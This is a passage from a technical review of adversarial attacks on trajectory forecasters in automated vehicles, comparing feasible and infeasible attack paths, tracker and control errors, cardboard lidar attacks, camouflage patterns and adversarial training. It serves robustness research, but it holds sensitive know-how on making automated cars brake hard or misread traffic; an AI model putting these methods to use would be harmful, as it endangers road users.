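| TNT | Search, corrected limits | 15.6% | 0% | 22.0% |
| TNT | SA-Attack | 72.4% | 0% | 12.0% |
| TNT | EL-Attack | 87.6% | 0% | 3.2% |

If both rates cover all 250 tests, at least 83% of the EL-Attack paths misled VectorNet without looking dangerous, compared with at most 10% of the search attack's paths. Physically feasible paths can still look dangerous. In the rows with corrected limits, every path respected the physical limits, but more than half of those against VectorNet counted as dangerous. So did 12% to 21% of the paths from SA-Attack, which Yin and colleagues designed for smoothness.

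The comparison has serious weaknesses, though. Bai and colleagues do not define a dangerous appearance or explain their cut-off of 1.0, and they infer that monitoring systems would miss their paths but do not test this on one. In the baseline results for the search attack and its corrected version, three of the four pairs of ADE and FDE match to the centimetre the values that Cao and colleagues had published for AgentFormer and Trajectron++ on nuScenes. Different forecasters on a different dataset are very unlikely to produce the same errors by chance. Until someone explains the match, the comparison of forecast errors is unreliable, and there is some doubt about the other columns.

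The design does not guarantee realism. A discriminator keeps the compressed numbers that encode the path within their normal distributions, but it never checks the path the decoder rebuilds from them. The decoder learns partly from the attack's objective, so it can learn to turn ordinary numbers into misleading paths. The network also receives the recorded future movements of both vehicles, which an attacker on the road would have to guess.

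Bai and colleagues also tried the attack on a real automated vehicle running TNT, but the attacking cars were only simulated. On a straight road, the forecast resembled a U-turn and the vehicle made an emergency stop. On a bend, the vehicle broke traffic rules and got stuck. Nobody drove the attacking paths or judged how they looked.

Bai and colleagues base their claim of realism on comparing one altered path with 1,000 normal ones, using dynamic time warping. Only one normal path (0.1%) fell in the closest band, with a distance of up to 3. They take this as a sign that the altered path is plausible, but the figure means little unless we know how many close neighbours a normal path has.

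A more informative test would set aside some recorded paths and measure how far each is from its nearest neighbour in the rest of the dataset, based on position relative to the lane, speed and acceleration. The tester would then measure the same distance for every altered path. If 5% of the set-aside paths and 40% of the altered ones are more than a certain distance from their nearest neighbour, the attack is producing unusual driving, even if each altered path stays close to its original.

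## Checking that the path can be driven and observed as computed

A path can meet every limit on acceleration and curvature, look like ordinary driving, and still fail on the road because the forecaster receives a slightly different one. Schumann and colleagues treat dynamic feasibility as what makes an attack reproducible in the real world, but it is only the first condition. If $\tilde x(t)$ is the computed path, the position that the forecaster receives for step $k$ is roughly

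$$z_k = \tilde x(t_k + \tau) + c_k + n_k,$$

where $\tau$ is the timing error, $c_k$ the driving error and $n_k$ the error of the detector and tracker. Experiments on recorded data usually set all three to zero.

### Guessing the traffic

Attacks on recorded scenes often use information that no driver has. Yin and colleagues, for example, give the attacker the future positions of every road user. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this information helps an attacker. In 75 Apolloscape scenarios, their attacker knew everyone's movements for the first three seconds, used GRIP++ to predict the other road users' movements for the next three, and computed an adversarial path for that second period. Averaged over six measures of forecast error, these attacks kept 95% of the effect they had when the attacker knew the real future movements.

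Using predicted traffic seems to weaken the attacks mainly on one measure, the forward shift. In the main GRIP++ results on Apolloscape, which cover 100 scenarios, attacks that pushed the forecast forwards shifted it by 4.80 m, or by 3.92 m with predicted traffic. The ADE under attack fell only from 7.14 to 6.82 m, and the sideways shifts hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the dominant role of the attacked car's own movement. Removing half or all of the other road users from the scene also made little difference to the error under attack.

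The 95% figure describes forecast error, not the ego vehicle's reaction. For a false lane change to cross the ego vehicle's path, the attacker also needs to predict the ego vehicle's speed quite well. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with a different attack, which places objects beside a parked car. Object positions that made the test vehicle plan a sudden stop at one speed posed no threat when it approached faster.

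Computing time is another obstacle. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, generating one path took between 13 and 44 seconds on average for GRIP++ and between 145 and 583 seconds for Trajectron++. An attacker whose traffic forecast covers three seconds cannot wait that long. Faster code, newer hardware, or a library of paths prepared for a particular stretch of road would help, although a prepared path will match the actual traffic less closely.

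### How closely a car follows a path

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker follows the computed path "exactly". Published controllers deviate from their paths by a few centimetres to more than a metre.

The smallest errors come from simulation. *Scalable High-Speed Lateral Control for Single-Body and Articulated Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaju, Southward and Ahmadian, 2026) simulated a lorry on two American motorway sections at up to 89 km/h. The root-mean-square sideways error was 5 to 8 cm at the tractor's axles and 30 to 34 cm at the trailer's rear axle.

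Real race cars do worse, though they drive near the limits of grip:

- The car in *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) stayed within 40 cm of its planned line while lapping about 2% slower than a former Formula 1 driver. Part of the error came from a bump that the controller's model left out.
- In *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024), the error averaged 32 cm and reached 1.3 m in bends, during a run with a top speed of 222 km/h.
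- The car in *LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing* (2026) ran about 1 m to the left of its line for a whole lap, with a standard deviation of 38 cm. Its speed was also off by about 4 m/s.

An attacker in town drives far more slowly than a race car but has to deal with real tyres, sensors and actuators. *Real-Time LPV-Based Non-Linear Model Predictive Control for Robust Trajectory Tracking* (2025) found somewhat larger sideways errors in real-time runs than in simulation, especially on long, sharp curves. A sideways error of 10 to 30 cm is therefore a reasonable guess, though only a guess, for an ordinary automated car. An error of that size leaves most of a 1 m perturbation intact but could exceed one of 10 or 20 cm.

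How fast the error changes matters at least as much as its size. Many forecasters measure positions relative to the car's current one, so a car that runs a steady 30 cm to the left still produces nearly the right history, unless a map places it too close to the lane line. The damage comes from changes between samples, which alter the apparent velocity. If the driving error has a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$ between successive samples, the resulting velocity error has a standard deviation of

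$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\Delta t}.$$

At 2 Hz, a 30 cm position error adds 0.19 m/s of error to the computed velocity if the correlation between consecutive errors is 0.95, but would add 0.85 m/s if they were uncorrelated. The larger figure is about as much as an attack adds by moving two neighbouring positions 20 cm in opposite directions. A tester therefore needs the error as a time series, because a published mean or maximum is not enough to determine whether an attack would still work.

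Errors along the road depend on speed control. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), a protocol for testing emergency braking, illustrates the precision required on a good test track. When the target vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², it has up to a second to reach that deceleration and must then stay within 0.5 km/h of the planned speed. An error of 0.5 km/h that lasts three seconds puts the car 42 cm from its planned position. Computed paths that switch between accelerating and braking every half-second require a faster response than this protocol does. The protocol also requires a dry, nearly level track with no other vehicles around, which an attacker in traffic does not have.

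### What the ego vehicle records

Unlike the nuScenes annotators, a live tracker cannot look at later frames, so it has less information about the current position than about earlier ones. The current position also matters most. Lou and colleagues perturbed one of five past states at a time and measured the average distance between the forecast and the ego vehicle's planned path. For AgentFormer, altering the oldest state reduced this distance from 6.3 to 5.9 m, while altering the current state reduced it to 3.9 m. For Trajectron++, altering the current state reduced it to 2.7 m.

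Studies of these attacks seem not to report how accurately a tracker follows an ordinary, undisturbed car. The next calculation therefore assumes several values. Suppose a forecaster extends a straight line through the last two positions in a nuScenes history. An attack moves the second-last position 15 cm to the right and the last one 15 cm to the left. Over the 12 forecast steps, the average leftward error is

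$$7.5 \times 0.15 + 6.5 \times 0.15 = 2.1 \text{ m},$$

which is above the 1.85 m threshold of Zhang and colleagues. The table adds independent random tracker errors to the two positions:

| Standard deviation of tracker error | Attacked forecasts more than 1.85 m to the left | Unattacked forecasts more than 1.85 m to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 0% |
| 5 cm | 69% | 0.01% |
| 10 cm | 60% | 3% |
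| 20 cm | 55% | 18% |

With noise, an attack that was certain to succeed works only about half the time. Noise also makes the forecaster go wrong without any attack, so with 20 cm of noise the attack raises the rate of wrong forecasts by only 37 percentage points. Smoothing in a real tracker would reduce these errors but also remove part of the attack. In the middle of a track, the three-position average that Zhang and colleagues use as a defence reduces a 15 cm zigzag to 5 cm but leaves a steady drift unchanged.

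The unknown sampling moment affects drivers as well as walkers. Suppose a car sways 10 cm to each side once a second, which takes a peak lateral acceleration of 3.9 m/s². A 2 Hz forecaster that samples at the peaks records the full sway. If it samples an eighth of a second after the peaks, the recorded sway shrinks to 7 cm to each side, and if it samples a quarter of a second after them, the car appears to drive straight. At 10 Hz, every peak is within 0.05 seconds of a sample, so the recorded sway is at least 9.5 cm. The sampling moment has little effect on recorded slow drifts at either rate.

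### Misleading several forecasts in a row

One way to deal with unknown timing is to compute a path that misleads every forecast over a longer period. On Apolloscape, misleading six successive forecasts means altering 11 positions. Six separate attacks could set 72 coordinates between them, but the shared path has only 22. Zhang and colleagues report the following averages over three forecasters:

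| Measure | One forecast | Every forecast for 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in ADE | 239% | 142% |
| Rise in FDE | 206% | 127% |
| Sideways deviation | 2.49 m | 0.95 m |
| Deviation along the road | 6.31 m | 1.55 m |
| Attacks beyond 1.85 m | 53.6% | 22% |

The ADE still more than doubles, but the deviations in a chosen direction fall by 62% and 75%. An attacker can keep forecasts inaccurate for three seconds fairly well, but maintaining a particular false impression, such as a lane change to the left, is much harder. The altered path also accounts only for forecasts made at the planned half-second intervals, so a sampling error can still weaken the effect on all six forecasts.

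The number of wrong forecasts an attacker needs depends on the planner. In the fake lane change described at the start, a few were enough to trigger hard braking. A planner that waited for several consistent forecasts would resist this attack but would also react later to a real car cutting in.

In another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a car about 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle performs a fake braking manoeuvre. Without the attack, the car kept an almost constant speed, and the forecasts placed it only 0.22 m too far back on average. A three-second attack raised this average error to 2.99 m. In one frame, the forecast path was half its original length, and the planning rules required the ego vehicle to slow down. Smoothing the history worked well against this attack because the attack relied on an unsteady speed. The delayed response of a real engine and brakes would probably weaken it too.

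The simulation with Apollo 6.0 tests more steps than the dataset experiments do, because Apollo made its own forecasts and braked in response. But Zhang and colleagues show only one scenario and do not report how many runs they made. They also do not say whether Apollo tracked the attacking car from simulated sensor data or received its exact position from the simulator. If it received the exact position, the test included no tracking error. The simulator test by Dong and colleagues also had no physical attacker.

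### Repeating the drive with realistic errors

A single run with exact positions shows the best case for the attacker. A better test runs the same attack many times with different errors:

1. Compute the path using predicted traffic, then evaluate it with the traffic that actually followed.
2. Have a controller drive the path repeatedly, on an empty test track or in a detailed vehicle simulator, and record where the car really goes. Keep each run as a complete sequence, because drawing a separate random error for every position would exaggerate the changes between samples.
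3. Put each driven path through the ego vehicle's detector and tracker. If this is impossible, add error sequences measured on similar cars at similar distances.
4. Start the sampling at a random moment.
5. Run every forecast during the encounter, and the planner as well.
6. Repeat all of this for the unaltered path with the same errors.

Euro NCAP's measurement rules suit the second step. They require testers to measure both vehicles' positions to within 3 cm and their speeds to within 0.1 km/h, at least 100 times per second. That is accurate enough to check whether a car reproduces a 10 cm perturbation.

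With 1,000 runs per scene, the standard error of a success rate is at most about 1.6 percentage points. The tester can then report the median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile of the forecast error, and how often the ego vehicle brakes hard, alongside the same figures for the unaltered path. The results should stay separate for each scene, because an attack that works in every run of one scene and never in another is a very different threat from one that works half the time in both, even though their averages are the same.

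The attacker deserves a fair chance too. A search that assumes perfect driving may pick a path that only works if the car hits every position to the centimetre. Lou and colleagues instead average the loss over several possible speeds of the ego vehicle, a technique called expectation over transformation. Applied to a driven path, the search would minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[L(\tilde X + e)\right],$$

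where $e$ stands for the driving, tracking and timing errors. It would probably favour slow drifts over zigzags, with a smaller effect in the perfect case and a larger one on the road. The final evaluation needs a fresh set of errors, since the search may have adapted to the ones it used.

### No attack driven with a real car

No published experiment appears to have had a real vehicle drive a computed path on a test track or a road to mislead another vehicle's forecaster. The dataset and simulator results are evidence about forecasters and planners, and the separate controller results are evidence about driving accuracy.

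Several studies come close to making this check. *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trained a car to cut in on an automated vehicle and tested it on a hardware-in-the-loop platform, which connects real components to a simulated road. *Beyond Crash* used a small model car that drove ahead of its victim indoors, but the victim followed patterns on a phone screen mounted on the attacker's rear rather than the attacker's path. The road test by Bai and colleagues used a real ego vehicle but simulated attackers.

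In some runs described in *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles*, a real car on the track responded to a simulated "ghost" opponent. A safe next step would be to reverse these roles by having a real car drive the computed path past a parked vehicle with working sensors, then feeding the recorded tracks into the forecaster and planner. This test would include driving and tracking errors without putting two moving cars near each other. A later test could use a moving sensor vehicle, which would add errors of its own.

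Some hostile manoeuvres do not need this precision. *D4+* (2025) searches simulated copies of automated vehicles for patterns of acceleration and braking that make them fail. Its motivating example is an abrupt cut-in that causes a crash, which malicious drivers anywhere could copy. Such a manoeuvre can be described in a sentence and should still work if the driver is off by half a metre. *D4+* tests the whole vehicle, so a crash does not by itself show that the forecaster was at fault.

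### Disturbing the sensors instead

An attacker can also change the recorded history without driving the path. Lou and colleagues leave a car parked at the roadside and place cardboard sheets around it. The sheets add points to the ego vehicle's lidar data, which causes the detector to misplace the parked car's bounding box and the forecaster to predict that the car will pull out.

The test used a real lidar-equipped car, a parked Tesla and two A3-sized sheets on tripods. The test car drove past at 5 or 10 km/h, and the driving software processed the recorded data afterwards. In 18 of 20 trials, the planned path changed by more than 1 m on average. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Randomly placed sheets never succeeded in five trials on either side of the road.

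This attack also depends on precise positions. It succeeded in three out of five trials when the sheets were moved 10 cm from their computed positions, and in one out of five when they were moved 30 cm. When the ego vehicle drove 1 m to the left of the expected line, the attack worked in two out of five trials, and 1 m to the right, in three out of five. But the attacker can measure and correct the position of a cardboard sheet because it stands still, which isn't possible with a moving car.

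The relevant limit for this attack is the range of errors that objects can cause in the detector, rather than limits on acceleration and steering, because the parked car does not move. In Lou and colleagues' tests, the recorded position mostly moved by less than 1 m in each direction, but the recorded heading sometimes reversed from one frame to the next. They used this to build an attack detector based on the bicycle model, which flagged 178 of 400 attacked scenes. It allowed steering angles of up to 1 radian, equivalent to a turning radius of 1.6 m, so a realistic limit might have caught more.

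The attack focuses on a single moment, when the ego vehicle reaches a chosen point. *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues, CVPR 2025) extends it to successive forecasts by searching for object positions that distort five frames in a row. The search uses simulated objects in 50 recorded nuScenes scenes. Over four consecutive forecasts, the parked car's predicted path collided with the ego vehicle's planned path in 53% of cases on average, compared with 26% for the earlier attack.

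Yu and colleagues also moved the ego vehicle away from the expected point. Under their attack, a 1 m offset raised the average distance between the two paths from 6.4 to 7.5 m, still below the 8.9 m without an attack. Under Lou and colleagues' attack, a 10 cm offset raised the distance from 7.2 to 10.3 m, which made the attack useless. That result is hard to reconcile with the trials on the real car, where half the attacks still worked at an offset of 1 m. The two studies measure success differently, and Yu and colleagues simulated the objects, so their comparison may exaggerate how fragile the older attack is.

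A similar attack targets cameras. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cover a vehicle with a fixed pattern whose appearance changes as the ego vehicle passes. The detector's estimate of the vehicle's position drifts over three frames, as if the vehicle were cutting in. In nuScenes scenes with a digitally added pattern, this caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases. The search for the pattern included random changes in the vehicle's position, distance and heading, so the pattern does not depend on one exact viewpoint.

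Lou et al. and Yu et al. both justify their approach by saying a car cannot follow a computed path precisely enough. That is plausible for small zigzags, but neither group measured it. The controller results above suggest that a car could follow a smooth path with shifts of half a metre or more.

### Danger to the attacker

In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (2023), Zheng, Ying and colleagues raised a different objection to driven attacks, that they may endanger the attacker. The danger depends on the attack's goal. In a fake lane change, the ego vehicle brakes and falls behind, so the driver following it probably faces the greatest risk. In a hidden lane change, the attacker moves in front of a vehicle that registers the manoeuvre late. A false-negative collision attack requires the attacker's car to crash.

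The danger will deter many attackers but not all, and software could drive the car with nobody inside. Zheng and colleagues avoid the risk by altering the map that the forecaster uses, which raised forecast errors by 29% to 110% on nuScenes. But their attacker needs permission to change files on the server that supplies the maps, and anyone with that access has already broken into the system. Placing cardboard beside a parked car requires no such access and keeps the attacker off the road, but it works only where the ego vehicle passes close by.

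## Measuring how far infeasible attacks overstate vulnerability

When an attack may use paths that no car can drive, the resulting error reflects both the forecaster's weakness against real driving and its reaction to impossible input. To separate the two, an experimenter can attack the same forecaster in the same scenes with and without physical limits. Two studies have done roughly this, with opposite results. The limits removed about three quarters of the added error in one study, but the most damaging attack in the other was feasible.

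### The left-turn experiment

Schumann and colleagues made the more direct comparison in 2025, using Trajectron++ on the L-GAP simulator data. All the attacks in the table were designed to raise the ADE, ran for 100 rounds and used the time-specific deviation bound of 0.9 m. Displacement is the largest shift of any position in the history, averaged over the scenes. The last column is the increase in ADE divided by this displacement.

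| Attack | ADE | Average acceleration | Displacement | Added ADE per metre of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | 0.51 m/s² | – | – |
| Free position changes | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² | 0.77 m | 5.1 m |
| Search attack | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² | 0.71 m | 4.1 m |
| Control changes | 1.030 m | 1.66 m/s² | 0.84 m | 1.1 m |
| Control changes with a future constraint | 0.250 m | 0.90 m/s² | 0.15 m | 0.9 m |

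Free position changes added 3.93 m to the ADE and control changes added 0.92 m, or 23% as much. The displacements were similar, so the limits on acceleration and curvature probably explain most of this difference.

Infeasible attacks cause larger errors because they can change a car's apparent speed more than driving can. If the last position jumps 0.77 m forwards within a tenth of a second, the apparent speed rises by 7.7 m/s, and a forecaster that extends this speed for 1.2 seconds is wrong by 5.8 m on average. A driven car whose acceleration changes by at most 2 m/s² can gain only about 1.9 m/s within the deviation bound, which gives an error of 2.1 m by the same calculation. Trajectron++ predicts how the car will accelerate and turn, then computes its path from the current speed, so much of an impossible speed carries over into its forecast.

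The further fall from 1.030 to 0.250 m is harder to interpret. The future constraint reduced the displacement from 0.84 to 0.15 m but hardly changed the added error per metre, so the attack did less damage mainly because it moved the car less. That may be a real effect of requiring the car to complete its turn, but the results suggest that the search also stopped too early. Under the same limits, an attack on the FDE raised the ADE to 0.581 m, more than twice what the attack on the ADE itself achieved. Even an attack designed to make the forecaster predict a collision raised it to 0.295 m. The ADE attack therefore failed to find drivable paths that did more damage.

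The logarithmic barrier is a likely cause, because it penalizes even movements far inside the 0.9 m bound. Errors are largest at the end of the forecast, so an attack on the FDE gains more from each small change and can overcome more of the penalty. The value of 0.250 m is therefore the result of this search, not an upper limit on what a driver could cause.

Other features of the experiment limit how far its result applies. The search attack's bounds came from data that include collisions, so the second attack in the table had almost no effective physical limits. All the scenes came from one type of junction, where most of the cars may have been standing still. Changing a slow car's controls has little effect on its path, but changing its positions can give even a parked car a high speed. These scenes therefore probably widen the gap between the two kinds of attack.

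Two entries in the published results also look like copying errors. The FDE for free position changes is lower than the ADE and repeats a value from the row below. The average shift for control changes, 0.525 m, appears elsewhere in the table as a different quantity. Judging by the other rows, the true value is probably about half that.

The size of the overstatement also depends on how damage is measured. In attacks designed to make the forecaster predict a collision, free position changes raised the share of colliding forecasts from 1.5% to 2.0%. Control changes raised it to between 2.0% and 2.1%, and the search attack left it at or below the normal rate. Impossible paths had no advantage on this measure, though none of the attacks had much effect.

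### AdvDO's comparison

Cao and colleagues compared attacks on all 150 nuScenes validation scenes. Besides the original search attack, they ran a corrected version called search*. It replaces the dataset statistics with the vehicle limits from *AdvSim*, and it limits curvature instead of the rate at which the heading changes. Every attack ran for 30 rounds. The table gives the ADE in metres and, in brackets, the share of altered paths that broke the curvature limit:

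| Forecaster | No attack | Search | Search* | Opt-end | Opt-init |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 (10%) | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 (9%) | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 (12%) | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 (14%) | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

Taken alone, the results for search and search* suggest an even greater overstatement than the left-turn experiment does. For AgentFormer with a map, the correction reduces the added error from 0.51 to 0.05 m. Without a map, it removes the added error, so a tester who ran only search* would conclude that the forecaster is robust.

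The two *AdvDO* variants contradict this conclusion. Opt-end keeps the car's current state fixed and still adds 0.34 to 0.60 m, about three quarters of what the original search attack adds. Opt-init adds 1.3 to 1.6 m, more than twice as much as the search attack. It also stays closer to the recorded history than the search attack does, at least for AgentFormer with a map, where Cao and colleagues measured this, so a larger permitted displacement does not explain its success. Since Opt-init also changes the current state, Opt-end gives the more cautious estimate.

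Even when the current state is fixed, the feasible attack can be stronger on other measures. For Trajectron++ with a map, Opt-end caused a slightly lower ADE than the search attack but a higher miss rate (47.5% against 44.4%) and more off-road forecasts (11.3% against 9.4%). Cao and colleagues also weighted each error by how strongly it would affect the ego vehicle's plan. For AgentFormer with a map, the weighted ADE was 1.38 m without an attack, 1.62 m under search, 1.39 m under search*, 1.57 m under Opt-end and 2.05 m under Opt-init. The attacks rank in the same order on ordinary ADE.

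The feasible attacks also affected two simulated planners, one that followed lane centres by fixed rules and one that used model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan. When the ego vehicle followed a single six-second plan, it collided in 26 of 150 scenes under the rule-based planner and in 10 under the other. When it replanned every half second, the counts fell to 12 and 7. Cao and colleagues report no collision counts for unattacked histories, so the attack may not have caused all of these collisions. They also report none for the search attack, so it is unclear whether infeasible paths would have done more harm.

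The studies' results differ partly because some of the infeasible attacks were much further from feasible than others. On L-GAP, the attack could freely move positions sampled at 10 Hz, where small shifts imply enormous accelerations. On nuScenes, the positions are half a second apart, and the search attack already limited acceleration and jerk. About nine in ten of its paths satisfied the curvature limit, so adding that limit should have had a much smaller effect.

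### How a weak search hides a weakness

The near-total failure of search* needs another explanation, and the likeliest is the search method. Let $E(\delta)$ be the forecast error for a perturbation $\delta$, and let $C$ be the set of perturbations that the limits permit. The forecaster's true worst case is

$$V(C) = \max_{\delta \in C} E(\delta).$$

A search returns one member of $C$, which need not be the worst. If it falls short by $s$, the experimenter measures $V(C) - s$. Comparing a loose set of limits with a feasible one therefore gives

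$$E_{\text{loose}} - E_{\text{feasible}} = \left(V_{\text{loose}} - V_{\text{feasible}}\right) + \left(s_{\text{feasible}} - s_{\text{loose}}\right).$$

Only the first bracket is the overstatement. The second measures how much worse the search performs under the stricter limits, and it is large when the search method handles them poorly.

Opt-end gives a rough estimate of how much error search* missed. Its paths use the same vehicle limits as search*, so a better search under those limits could have found similar paths. If so, search* missed at least 0.35 m of error for AgentFormer with a map. The estimate is rough because search* may have kept the original attack's jerk limits, which *AdvDO* does not have.

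The search attack shrinks the whole perturbation when any single value breaks a limit, and a curvature limit makes this shrinking much more severe for slow cars. Suppose a car moves at 1 m/s and the search shifts one position 25 cm sideways and another 50 cm along the road. The sideways shift is about ten times too large for a curvature limit of 0.2 1/m. The attack therefore shrinks both shifts to about a tenth of their size, although the car could have made most of the shift along the road.

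Thirty rounds may also have been too few. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100, with an optimiser that moves each coordinate by about a centimetre per round. If Cao and colleagues used the same step size, their search could move a position only about 30 cm from its random starting point, well short of the 1 m bound. Giving each method the same number of rounds favours whichever makes faster progress.

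The FDE results show the same weakness in the search. For Trajectron++ without a map, search* raised the FDE only from 5.00 to 5.25 m. Opt-end, with similar vehicle limits, raised it to 7.54 m, close to the 8.02 m of the original search attack. Most of the increase in error was therefore possible within the limits.

### Large errors from small feasible changes

In March 2026, Schumann and colleagues published further results for attacks that constrain both the control inputs and the future path. In the roundabout recordings (rounD), the attacked forecast concerns a car that tries to enter in front of the ego vehicle. The table gives the ADE in metres for forecasters without any defence:

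| Forecaster and dataset | No attack | 0.25 m bound | 0.5 m bound | 1 m bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |

These errors are not comparable with those from 2025, even where the forecaster and dataset have the same names. Trajectron++ now has an unattacked ADE of 0.473 m on L-GAP, four times the earlier value, so the settings or the training must differ. Comparisons within the table are safer.

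Which forecaster is more vulnerable under a 0.25 m bound depends on the dataset. On rounD, the bound multiplied the error of Trajectron++ by 43 and raised that of ADAPT by 22%. On L-GAP, it raised ADAPT's error by 60% and that of Trajectron++ by 40%, so the rounD results don't show that Trajectron++ is fragile and ADAPT robust in general.

The jump on rounD is also larger than the altered driving can easily explain. An unattacked error of 0.116 m suggests that the forecasts cover only a second or two. If acceleration can change by up to 2 m/s², as in the 2025 experiment, a car that stays within 0.25 m of its recorded positions can change its final speed by at most about 1.4 m/s. Extending that change for 1.2 seconds gives an average error of about 1.2 m, but Trajectron++ was wrong by almost 5 m.

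The size of the bound barely mattered either. A straight line through the errors at bounds of 0.25 m and 1 m would give an error of 4.5 m at a bound of zero, but the measured error there is 0.116 m. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from running a history through the attack procedure at all, however little the attack moves the car.

One possible cause is that the procedure removes fine details from the tracks as well as changing the path. It extracts control inputs from the recorded positions, rebuilds the history with the vehicle model and may smooth it. A forecaster trained on the original tracks could have learned to rely on those details. Trajectron++ may rely on them more than ADAPT does, which would fit its much lower error on unaltered rounD tracks.

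The defence experiments in the same article, which used randomized smoothing with 20 noisy copies of each history, offer some support. When noise in the control inputs rose from a nominal 0.25 m to 1 m, the error of Trajectron++ rose from 2.8 to 10.6 m on attacked histories, but only from 0.53 to 0.79 m on unattacked ones. More noise should make an alteration of at most 25 cm matter less, so the attacked histories seem to differ from the others in some way that noise does not hide.

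Training with noisy control inputs, at a noise level of 0.25 m, reduced the attacked error from 4.989 to 0.487 m but raised the unattacked error to 0.376 m. This training would help if unfamiliar processing were the cause, because it exposes the forecaster to histories that the vehicle model has rebuilt, but it would also help if Trajectron++ were truly oversensitive to small changes in driving. Training with noisy positions, which needs no rebuilding, reduced the attacked error only to 1.171 m.

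Confirming either explanation requires a test that rebuilds the histories with zero perturbation. If the error stays near 5 m, an attacker's driving did not cause it. The forecaster would still have a real weakness, since a software update to the tracker might trigger the same error. Until someone runs this test, the L-GAP results are better evidence about feasible attacks. In those results, the error grows steadily with the bound, and at a bound of 1 m the attacks add 1.6 m of error for Trajectron++ and 1.8 m for ADAPT.

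### Random noise with and without a vehicle model

The 2026 article also contains a comparison that involves no attack. Schumann and colleagues added random noise to unattacked histories, either to the positions or to the control inputs, and tried to match the size of the resulting movement. Independent position noise creates jitter that no car could produce, whereas control noise gives a smoother path. The table shows the ADE in metres for noise of 0.25 m, without retraining:

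| Forecaster and dataset | No noise | Position noise | Control noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 1.504 | 0.494 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.420 | 1.164 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 0.341 | 0.533 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.471 | 0.637 |

Position noise nearly tripled ADAPT's error on rounD, while control noise slightly reduced it. For this forecaster, a robustness test with position noise would greatly overstate the effect of similar changes in driving. For Trajectron++, however, control noise caused the larger errors. Schumann and colleagues caution that they cannot guarantee the two kinds of noise are equally large. Even so, the results suggest that no single correction factor can convert the error from an infeasible test into that from a feasible one.

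### Forecasters from 2025 and 2026

No published constrained attack appears to have been tested on a forecaster introduced in 2025 or 2026. The March 2026 defence study used Trajectron++ from 2020 and ADAPT from 2023. Li and colleagues tested their attack, which appeared the same month, on Trajectron++ and GRIP++. The 2026 journal version of the left-turn study, by Schumann and co-authors, adds a second forecaster and more datasets, and again reports significantly larger errors and collision rates under attack.

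*STEP* contains the broadest constrained test. Schumann and colleagues attacked ADAPT, AutoBot and Wayformer on rounD. They also ran the altered histories through FJMP, which they could not attack directly because its preprocessing blocks the gradient calculation. The four forecasters date from 2022 and 2023.

The attacks had a real effect on the version of ADAPT trained only on rounD, and its size depended on the permitted displacement and on which forecaster the attack targeted. ADAPT's error rose from 1.735 m to 1.821, 1.991 and 2.319 m at displacement bounds of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m. Histories computed against the other forecasters raised its error to at most 1.827 m.

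Wayformer's error rose from 1.359 m to between 10.16 and 10.31 m, regardless of the bound or which forecaster the attack targeted. At the 1 m bound, histories computed against ADAPT raised Wayformer's error slightly more than histories computed against Wayformer itself. FJMP's error rose from 2.022 m to about 12.6 m, although no attack targeted it. As with AutoBot, a shared processing step could explain such uniform errors.

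Histories perturbed to attack AutoBot, with a 0.25 m bound, reduced ADAPT's error from 1.735 to 1.620 m. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the smoothing applied along with the perturbation may have helped. If so, this processing could also worsen another forecaster's results. *STEP* nevertheless attributes most of the differences between forecasters to their designs and to the size and variety of their training data. Versions trained only on the larger Argoverse 2 dataset deteriorated less, with Wayformer's error rising from 3.2 to about 8.3 m. However, more varied training could also have made them less sensitive to the processing.

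### Training against the wrong paths

Unrealistic attacks can also mislead efforts to defend a forecaster. Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the forecaster to predict the correct future despite them. In the supplement to *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues report the ADE of three versions of AgentFormer with a map:

| Training | No attack | Search attack | Opt-init attack |
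|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.83 m | 2.34 m | 3.39 m |
| Against the search attack | 2.69 m | 2.72 m | 2.81 m |
| Against Opt-init | 2.38 m | 2.42 m | 2.54 m |

Training against the search attack raised the forecaster's error even under that attack, from 2.34 m to 2.72 m. Training against Opt-init gave lower errors in all three conditions. Cao and colleagues conclude that realistic paths are essential for improving robustness, and the results support using them.

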